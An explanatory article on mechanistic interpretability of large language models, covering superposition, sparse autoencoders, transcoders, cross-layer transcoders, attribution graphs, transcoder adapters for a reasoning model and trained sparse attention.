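# Making frontier language models interpretable: adding it after training or building it into pretraining

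## What makes a model hard to read, and when that can be changed

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, have many billions of numerical parameters. Developers design the training procedure, but the model learns its methods for producing answers during training, and nobody writes them down. Interpretability researchers try to recover those methods. Those in the field's mechanistic branch study the numbers inside the network as well as the text it produces.

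Retrofitting means applying interpretability tools to a model, or modifying the model, after pretraining (the long first phase of training). Built-in interpretability means using the architecture, constraints or losses of pretraining to make the model's internal computation easier to read. Analysis after training has long been the default, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of built-in methods. Both approaches have to deal with how the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, stores and moves information.

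### How a transformer computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then adds something to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer as two additions, h′ = h + Attn(h) followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h is the residual stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it.

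Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to the stream's size. The units between the two matrices are called neurons. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

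The weights are the entries of all these matrices, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt once training ends. Activations are the numbers the weights produce from a particular text, and they change with every token. Some interpretability methods act on weights and others on activations. Weights and activations are easy to confuse here because both can be "sparse".

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025), OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has a loss of 2.25, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten.

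Nothing in that loss rewards computation that people can follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the root of the problem, because tools applied after training look for structure that training did not encourage. This account is slightly too strong, since readable structure sometimes develops anyway. Vision models, for example, contain neurons that detect curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such clean neurons seem to be rare in language models.

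### Superposition

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron a more natural unit to interpret than a single coordinate of the residual stream. But most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

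The leading explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a model's activations than there are dimensions. (A feature, for now, is a direction that is active when some property of the text is present.) Suppose a model has to keep track of three properties, whether a passage is French, computer code or legal language, and has only two numbers to do it with. Three properties cannot each have a number to themselves. They can each have a direction, however, if the directions point 120 degrees apart:

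| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a property, a later layer multiplies the current activations by that property's row and adds up the results. For a passage with only French, the activations are (1, 0) and the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which correctly leaves only French, at full strength. For a passage with both French and code, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both properties show up at half strength. If all three properties are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

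Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the properties occur on the same token. If each of three properties is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1% of the tokens with any of them have more than one. If each is present on half of all tokens, that share rises to more than half.

Someone who inspects one neuron at a time, reading a single column of the table, often can't tell what a value means. A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean code or legal language. A zero on neuron 2 could mean French, none of the three, or code and legal language at once. The model can still tell most of these cases apart because later layers combine both neurons in the right proportions.

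Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn this kind of arrangement. They gave a network five artificial features of differing importance and two dimensions to hold them. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real models have thousands of dimensions and room to pack in far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

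Rare features are therefore the most likely to be packed into shared directions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. A feature that matters a lot to a safety reviewer but seldom helps predict a token is less likely to get its own direction.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to measuring superposition directly in a real language model. They built a small model of children's stories with unusually readable neurons, then trained ordinary dense MLP layers to do the same job. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. But the model had only five layers and a vocabulary suited to small children. For large models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons can arise even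 when a model has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and the tools that search for packed features can return tidy results even when no features were packed together.

Superposition is only half of the difficulty, because each neuron in an ordinary dense network also connects to thousands of others. Even a researcher who knew what every feature meant would have an enormous number of interactions to trace. Draye and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add two-digit numbers and found that it spread information about each digit across all the token positions. The model got the sums right, but its training did not favor a simple procedure.

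### Features, circuits, sparsity and ablation

The working definition of a feature is a direction or unit inside a model that is active when the text has some property. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the literature uses the word in at least three senses: a property of the data, such as "is a noun"; a component on which the model's later computation depends; and a direction that an interpretability tool returns. Much of the argument over tools added after training is about whether the model uses the directions they return. The best-known such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

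A circuit is a set of internal units and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually complete example in a model trained on Python code. The circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another identifies whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

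"Sparse" means that most entries are zero, and L0 is the number that are not. The following papers count different things, so their L0 values can't be compared with each other. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count weights, and leave about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Draye and colleagues count attention edges, the links between one token position and another. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) count the active features per token in each layer, and report averages from 0.1 to 10.

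To find out whether a unit matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many texts, and measure how the output changes. They test whether a proposed circuit is enough for a behaviour by ablating everything outside it, and whether the behaviour needs the circuit by ablating the circuit itself. The choice of replacement value can change the result, since zero may be a value the unit almost never takes, and later layers may react to it in ways that are not typical of normal operation. Korznikov and colleagues use zero, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use the average. Draye and colleagues try both for each model and report whichever gives the smaller circuit.

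### Where each method enters a model's life

Developers first choose a model's architecture, which sets how many layers it has, how wide they are, and what each one does. Two kinds of built-in interpretability method begin at this stage. One inserts a concept layer, which expresses the model's state as a weighted sum of concept vectors before the model predicts a token. The other changes the layers so that only a few units can be active at once.

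Pretraining comes next, and turns random weights into a working model. The company Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B, a concept-layer model, on 1.2 trillion tokens (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). The model learns by filling in masked tokens, a variation on predicting the next one. Weight sparsity is also imposed during pretraining. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, and keep fewer of them as training goes on.

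Mid-training is a shorter run on more selective data. For Steerling-8B, it used another 150 billion tokens, with extra code and mathematics. Post-training makes a text predictor useful to people by training it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Retrofits become possible once pretraining is over. Draye and colleagues make attention sparse by further training a finished model on ordinary text. Other researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and fit a separate network to its activations. A transcoder, for instance, is a sparse network trained to imitate what an MLP layer computes.

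Developers keep updating their models after release. Any update to the weights can make a tool fitted to the old version out of date, since the new version may no longer produce the activations the tool describes. Hu and colleagues study this problem with transcoder adapters, which approximate only the change that fine-tuning made to each MLP layer. A built-in concept layer stays in the architecture after an update, though further training could still shift what its concepts stand for.

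Madsen and colleagues think it matters a lot whether a constraint is added before or after pretraining, because pretraining forms a model's representations and fine-tuning can only rearrange them. They say their recipe also works in fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees. The results of Draye and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining can still rearrange a good deal. Their post-training left OLMo-7B with 0.44% of its attention edges, and the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29.

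### Two questions to ask of any method

Interpretability methods differ in when they are applied and in whether they make the deployed model itself interpretable or produce a separate interpretable object. These differences combine in various ways, though people often assume that methods added after training only describe an opaque model and that methods built into pretraining always produce a readable one.

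| | The interpretable object is the deployed model | The interpretable object stands beside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Added after pretraining** | Post-trained sparse attention | Transcoders and transcoder adapters; weight-sparse models bridged to an existing dense model |
| **Built in during pretraining** | Concept-layer models; weight-sparse models, if people use them directly | Weight-sparse models studied for clues about other models |

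Weight-sparse models appear three times because where they belong depends on how people use them. A developer could in principle deploy one, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues doubt that such models will ever reach frontier capability, since they are so inefficient to train and run. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a more modest use, in which researchers catalogue the circuits of sparse models to guide their study of frontier ones. The third use is to train bridges, which are maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary dense one. The sparse model is made sparse during its own training, but the dense model, which is the one people would run, is already finished when the work starts, so for that model the method is a retrofit.

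Anything in the right-hand column raises a question of fidelity. Output fidelity is how closely a replacement or explanation reproduces the original model's predictions, and mechanistic fidelity is how closely it matches the steps the original takes to reach them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) both point out that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so high output fidelity does not establish mechanistic fidelity.

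The left-hand column corresponds roughly to intrinsic interpretability. In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components "lie on the critical computation path", so that changing them directly changes the model's output. Components can meet this definition even if they are added after pretraining. For example, the survey lists B-cos language models as intrinsic, although they are made by taking a pretrained model, swapping in a different kind of transformation and fine-tuning. Post-trained sparse attention also meets the definition, because the model moves information through the few edges that remain. A transcoder does not, because the original model computes its answer without it.

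The test is easier to pass than it sounds. Every neuron in an ordinary dense transformer also lies on the computation path, but that doesn't make it readable, so whether a model passes depends on what counts as "interpretable". A model can also pass without running its whole computation through the readable part. Some designs let information bypass their concepts through a side channel to preserve performance, and the survey still classes them as intrinsic.

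Madsen and colleagues also require that the explained variables take part in producing the output, and they add four conditions. An explanation must correctly predict the effect of an intervention, training must have prepared the model for interventions of that kind, the human-readable labels must be accurate, and the labelled variables must account for a stated share of each prediction, with the remainder reported. Even a model that meets all five conditions is interpretable only for the particular questions those conditions cover, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

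## Transcoders and adapters fitted to a finished model

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the simplest of the tools that researchers fit to a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(E x + b),  x̂ = D f + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and f lists the amount of each. In the earlier example with two neurons and three properties, a good dictionary would have one column each for French, code and legal language. A French passage has activations (1, 0). The encoder would turn these into (1, 0, 0), which is easy to read, and the decoder would turn it back into (1, 0).

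Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second counts the active features (their L0), and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead, because a count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise with gradients. But that penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. Newer designs determine whether a feature is active separately from how strongly. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU, which McDougall and colleagues use, zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

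### Imitating a layer instead of its activations

An SAE shows what is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer produced it. One could fit an SAE before the layer and another after it, then measure which early features affect which late ones. But the effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the measurement holds only for the prompt tested. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature in one sentence. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do.

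A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It takes the MLP's input x and tries to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(E x + b),  ŷ = D z + c

The loss is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. Because the features now produce the layer's output, the direct connection between two features in different layers is the dot product of the first feature's decoder column and the second feature's encoder row, a single number that is the same on every prompt. Multiplying it by the first feature's activation gives that feature's contribution to the second on the current prompt.

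The fixed part can be informative on its own. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so before looking at any text they could tell that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Transcoder features seem at least as readable as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger difference on an automated test, in which one language model describes a feature from examples and a model then uses the description to pick out new texts that activate it. On Pythia-160M,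 a small open model, accuracy was 78.7% for transcoders and 70.2% for SAEs, where guessing would give 50%. But swapping the transcoder into the model raised its loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE's 1.10%.

Paulo and colleagues add a skip connection to reduce that loss. With only 32 features active, a transcoder's output can respond to at most 32 directions of its input at a time, whereas an MLP layer can respond to many more. Part of what an MLP does is also roughly linear, and a plain transcoder has to spend features on imitating it. The skip transcoder adds one more matrix, S, that carries the input straight to the output:

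ŷ = D z + S x + c

Adding a skip connection cut the loss increase on Pythia-160M to 0.73% and raised the accuracy of the descriptions to 80.9%. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the loss increase was 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE. The drawback is that some of the layer's output now comes from a matrix without labelled features. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting that matrix to future work.

### Features that write to many layers

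When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often appears in several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. Someone tracing the answer back to the prompt has to follow all seven steps, and the chain breaks if one layer's transcoder lacks the feature.

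A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) z(k)

Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together to minimize the sum of the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty. In the Copenhagen example, the chain collapsed into features at layer 1. For another analogy prompt, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the original model may have used the longer chain. They also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, a pattern that the cross-layer version does not show. That version is simpler to read partly because its causal structure differs from the original model's.

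Cross-layer transcoders are still far from perfect substitutes for a model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy tokens.

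### From transcoders to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues get around this by correcting the replacement for one prompt at a time. The product is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to a particular output token. It takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its activations, its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale vectors between layers.
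2. Run the transcoders on the recorded activations and list the active features. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoders' output from the MLP's true output, and keep the difference as an error term.
3. Freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values. One feature can now affect another only through multiplication by constants and addition, apart from the threshold each feature must pass to become active.
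4. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. Work backwards from the output, and give each edge the source's activation times its connection to the target.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, counting indirect influence along every path.

If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes words starting with D is 0.5, the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the features sit at different token positions, the connection also includes the frozen attention weights that carried information between those positions. All the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from a constant, so each edge measures how much its source contributes to that input.

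After step 3, the corrected replacement reproduces all the original model's activations on that prompt. The match is guaranteed because the error terms supply whatever the transcoders missed, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

The last two steps make the graph small enough to use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the graphs include at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Ameisen and colleagues prune much further, then group similar features by hand. They score the pruned graph's completeness, which is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than from errors or discarded nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph scored 0.87 and a 55-node graph scored 0.70.

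The finished graph is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit using a feature for "ends in 6" plus "ends in 9". When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but not exactly what would replace it.

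In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for making these graphs, so researchers can also apply the method to open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic but removes part of the explanation. The graph shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without showing how the model selected that word. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omits the step that identified B as correct.

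*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this. Before normalisation, an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is attending and one from the position it might attend to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" in those heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead.

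The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues keep each route one step long by fitting SAEs to the residual stream at every layer, but their graphs therefore lose the linear paths through MLPs that transcoders provide. The method also explains individual attention scores better than it explains why a head attends to one token over others, which may be because the other tokens scored low.

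Error terms are the other large gap. They affect later nodes but have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, obfuscated with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to reconstruct the model worst on unusual text like this, which is also what someone trying to evade a safeguard would write.

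Newer designs reduce the errors without removing them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that can use more active features in some layers than in others. Over 100 prompts, its average completeness score was 0.902, and its replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors, was 0.617. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of active features, scored only 0.008 and 0.04 lower. Ameisen and colleagues had found a much wider gap on one example prompt, with replacement scores of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer ones. The benefit of a cross-layer design may therefore depend a lot on the model and on how well researchers train the per-layer transcoders.

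Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss part of the explanation when a model answers because something switched off a feature that would have stopped it. Ameisen and colleagues report one such circuit, in which features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. They had to compare prompts about known and unknown names to find it.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind released a large set of ready-made SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, the company's family of open-weight models. The set covers the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

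| Tool | What it covers | Gemma 3 sizes |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, at every layer | All five |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | The MLP at every layer | All five |
| Crosscoders (SAEs trained on several layers at once) | Four layers spread through the model | All five |
| Cross-layer transcoders | The MLPs at all layers together | 270M and 1B |

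The standard SAEs and transcoders have about 16,000 or 262,000 features and target about 10 or about 100 active features per token. The release adds more settings at four depths in each model, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features.

The memory and computation they require are probably why the cross-layer transcoders stop at 1 billion parameters. Each layer's features need a decoder for their own layer and for every later one, so a model with 20 layers needs 210 decoder matrices and one with 60 layers needs 1,830. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation in a straightforward implementation. McDougall and colleagues exploited sparsity to make the computation grow roughly linearly, and started training from the finished single-layer tools. They still had to split the parameters across many devices.

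For circuit work, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends ordinary per-layer transcoders with skip connections, which it calls "strictly beneficial". It suggests that users may prefer the narrower ones, because tracing circuits through wide transcoders in a big model can take a lot of computation. Anyone using this release to study the 4, 12 or 27 billion parameter models has to use per-layer transcoders anyway.

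When a model is updated, its existing SAEs can be trained further instead of replaced. McDougall and colleagues did this for the instruction-tuned models, starting with the SAEs they had fitted to each pretrained model and training them on conversations with its instruction-tuned version. This takes less compute than starting again and makes the two sets of features easier to compare. But the new SAEs still describe everything in the instruction-tuned model, so a researcher has to work out separately which parts fine-tuning changed.

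### Transcoder adapters: learning only the change

Hu and colleagues address that problem directly. Their target model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Distill from here on), which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from a larger reasoning model. A normal transcoder for R1-Distill would have to reproduce each MLP from scratch. A transcoder adapter T runs beside the base model's MLP, which stays frozen, and has to supply only the difference:

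MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

Hu and colleagues do this at all 28 layers at once, with 8,192 features in each adapter. The replacement model has R1-Distill's attention layers and embeddings, the base model's MLPs, and the adapters. The researchers train only the adapters, using 50,000 reasoning transcripts (about 380 million tokens) from another reasoning model.

The output loss compares the replacement's next-token probabilities with R1-Distill's using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. With this loss alone, the adapters could match R1-Distill's predictions through different intermediate computations, so Hu and colleagues also compare the hidden states (the residual stream after each layer). If h is R1-Distill's hidden state and ĥ is the replacement's, the hidden-state loss is ‖ĥ − h‖² / ‖h‖², summed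 over the layers.

Two hidden states can be numerically close and still have different effects on later layers. The bridging losses test for this by joining the two models. One runs the replacement up to some layer, passes its hidden state to the remaining layers of R1-Distill, and compares the final prediction with R1-Distill's. The other starts with R1-Distill and finishes with the replacement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues proposed this kind of loss for linking weight-sparse models to dense ones. Running it at every layer takes a lot of compute, so Hu and colleagues pick one layer at random in each training step. When they left out the bridging losses, the hidden states still matched closely, but predictions from the joined models got noticeably worse.

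The objective combines four equally weighted losses (output, hidden-state and one bridging loss in each direction) with a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder vector.

Hu and colleagues measured top-1 error, the share of token positions where a model's most likely next token differs from R1-Distill's:

| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
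| Hybrid: R1-Distill with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| Hybrid plus adapters, L0 = 0.1 | 13.6% |
| Hybrid plus adapters, L0 = 10 | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fully fine-tuned | 8.5% |

The hybrid is the most important comparison because it already contains everything in R1-Distill except the changed MLPs. The bottom row shows about how well any change to the MLPs could do with this training data. An L0 of 0.1 means that, on average, one feature in a given layer is active every ten tokens. Even adapters that sparse close about three quarters of the gap between the hybrid and the bottom row, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features per token. The change that fine-tuning makes to an MLP is evidently much easier to describe than the whole MLP.

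The replacement models can also write long answers. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, they typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added, with responses about as long as R1-Distill's. But small errors on single tokens add up over an answer of several thousand tokens, and the replacement models got stuck in repetitive text more often. This happened in 3.3% of responses with the densest adapters and about 12% with the sparsest, compared with 0.2% for R1-Distill.

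### Why the model says "Wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with words like "wait" or "hmm". Hu and colleagues made an attribution graph for one case, in which the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70 and then wrote "Wait". The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the token "70" and no adapter features for verification or doubt, so it gave no sign that the model was checking its answer.

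Most of the contribution came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features depended on few other adapter features, apart from some that are active on the formatting tokens around the user's prompt. Hu and colleagues then searched all 229,000 adapter features and found 4,812 that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to those formatting tokens, together about 2.4% of the total.

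Removing both groups of features cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, the 2025 AIME competition. Adding only these features to the hybrid, which otherwise almost never produces "wait", raised its rate to 8.2 per thousand tokens. Either group alone had a much smaller effect, so the two work together.

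Those results come from the replacement model, which nobody deploys, so Hu and colleagues also tested R1-Distill itself. They added a version of the adapter that counteracts the hesitation features, at half strength because full strength made the model incoherent. R1-Distill's responses also became shorter, with a slight loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the features affect the real model, though the intervention is cruder than the one in the replacement.

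A language model also sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activates them. Only 8.6% were specific to reasoning behaviour, such as expressing doubt or revisiting an assumption. About 48% concerned ordinary language, and 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and code. Much of the effect of reasoning training may therefore be extra domain knowledge. However, a count of features is a rough guide, since a few features could matter more than thousands of others.

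An adapter explains only changes to MLPs. The replacement model includes the changes to attention and embeddings, but nothing decomposes them into features. The hybrid's short answers show that these changes alone don't produce the reasoning behaviour, but they could still contribute to it. The base model also stays unexplained. Edges in an adapter's attribution graph pass through the base MLPs, which the graph treats only as connections between adapter features. If the base model had a harmful tendency that fine-tuning didn't change, no adapter feature would need to represent it. The evidence so far comes from a single pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and R1-Distill learned to reason by imitating a larger model's transcripts.

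### Whether a dictionary is needed at all

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) challenges an assumption behind all these methods, that a model's own neurons are a poor place to look for circuits. The paper argues that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features put the neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

The first is which part of the MLP researchers analyzed. Earlier work often used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, before that mixing, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. The second is the method for estimating each unit's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinearities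 at their values on the current input, much as an attribution graph does, and needs only one backward pass.

Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where the next verb must be "like", not "likes". When they kept about 200 neurons and set the rest to their averages, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost unchanged. When they ablated those 200 instead, the preference nearly disappeared. A similar number of SAE features did no better.

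Arora and colleagues also reproduced a finding that had originally relied on cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to identify Texas as the state and then Austin as its capital. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model give the state instead of its capital.

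Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons in their tests, but they selected the neurons by setting weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the relevant comparison would be to run the same tracing method with neurons in place of features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a related doubt about what transcoders learn, because it finds that many of their features are near-copies of single neurons, including features in circuits that earlier studies had described. Processing the neurons' own activations produced features about as focused on one meaning as a transcoder's. The transcoders also found some readable features that no neuron matches, for colours and particular pairs of words, but it is uncertain whether the original model represents them.

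Training a dictionary takes compute, and using one adds reconstruction error, while neurons are already there and reproduce the layer exactly. A dictionary therefore needs to have some benefit over neurons, and Arora and colleagues recommend that every new dictionary method include that comparison. Their own main test covers a simple point of grammar, so their result is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. They also concede that even a small circuit, if reasonably comprehensive, has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and the 23 neurons in the Dallas example were selected by hand.

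Transcoder adapters are useful mainly because their features represent only what fine-tuning changed, whereas a neuron in a fine-tuned model combines that change with what pretraining gave it. Adapter features were only slightly more readable than neurons in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Descriptions based on the strongest examples picked out the right texts with 82 to 84% accuracy for adapter features and 80% for neurons.

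## Making a finished model's attention or weights sparse

A transcoder leaves the original model unchanged and adds a component that is easier to interpret. Another option is to reduce the number of connections a researcher has to trace. Draye and colleagues do this for attention by training a finished model further. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros.

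### A gate on every attention edge

The weights in an ordinary attention head can be tiny but are never exactly zero, so a little information still flows along every edge. Draye and colleagues add a gate that can shut an edge completely. If token i has query vector qᵢ and an earlier token j has key vector kⱼ, the gate is

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The head multiplies each attention weight by its gate, then adds up the information from the other tokens as usual. Since the gate uses the query and key vectors that the model already has, the pretrained weights fit into the new layer unchanged.

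Training penalises the expected number of open gates. Suppose a token could attend to three others, with scores of 4, −2 and −6. The gates open with probabilities of about 0.98, 0.12 and 0.002, so the expected number of open gates is 1.10. This sum changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can reduce it. The gates still jump between 0 and 1, so Draye and colleagues compute the gradients with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which uses a smooth approximation of each random draw.

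A penalty of fixed strength would be hard to set, because too much damages the model and too little leaves attention dense. Draye and colleagues choose the acceptable loss instead:

minimise Σ E|A_ℓ| subject to CE ≤ τ

E|A_ℓ| is the expected number of edges in layer ℓ, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and τ is the target. They turn the constraint into a term with an adjustable multiplier λ:

Σ E|A_ℓ| + λ(CE − τ)

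Training alternates between changing the model to lower this total and adjusting λ. While the loss is below the target, λ falls and sparsity matters relatively more. If the loss exceeds the target, λ rises and prediction takes priority. OLMo-7B's loss spiked about a quarter of the way through training, and the pressure for sparsity automatically eased until the model recovered. An additional loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

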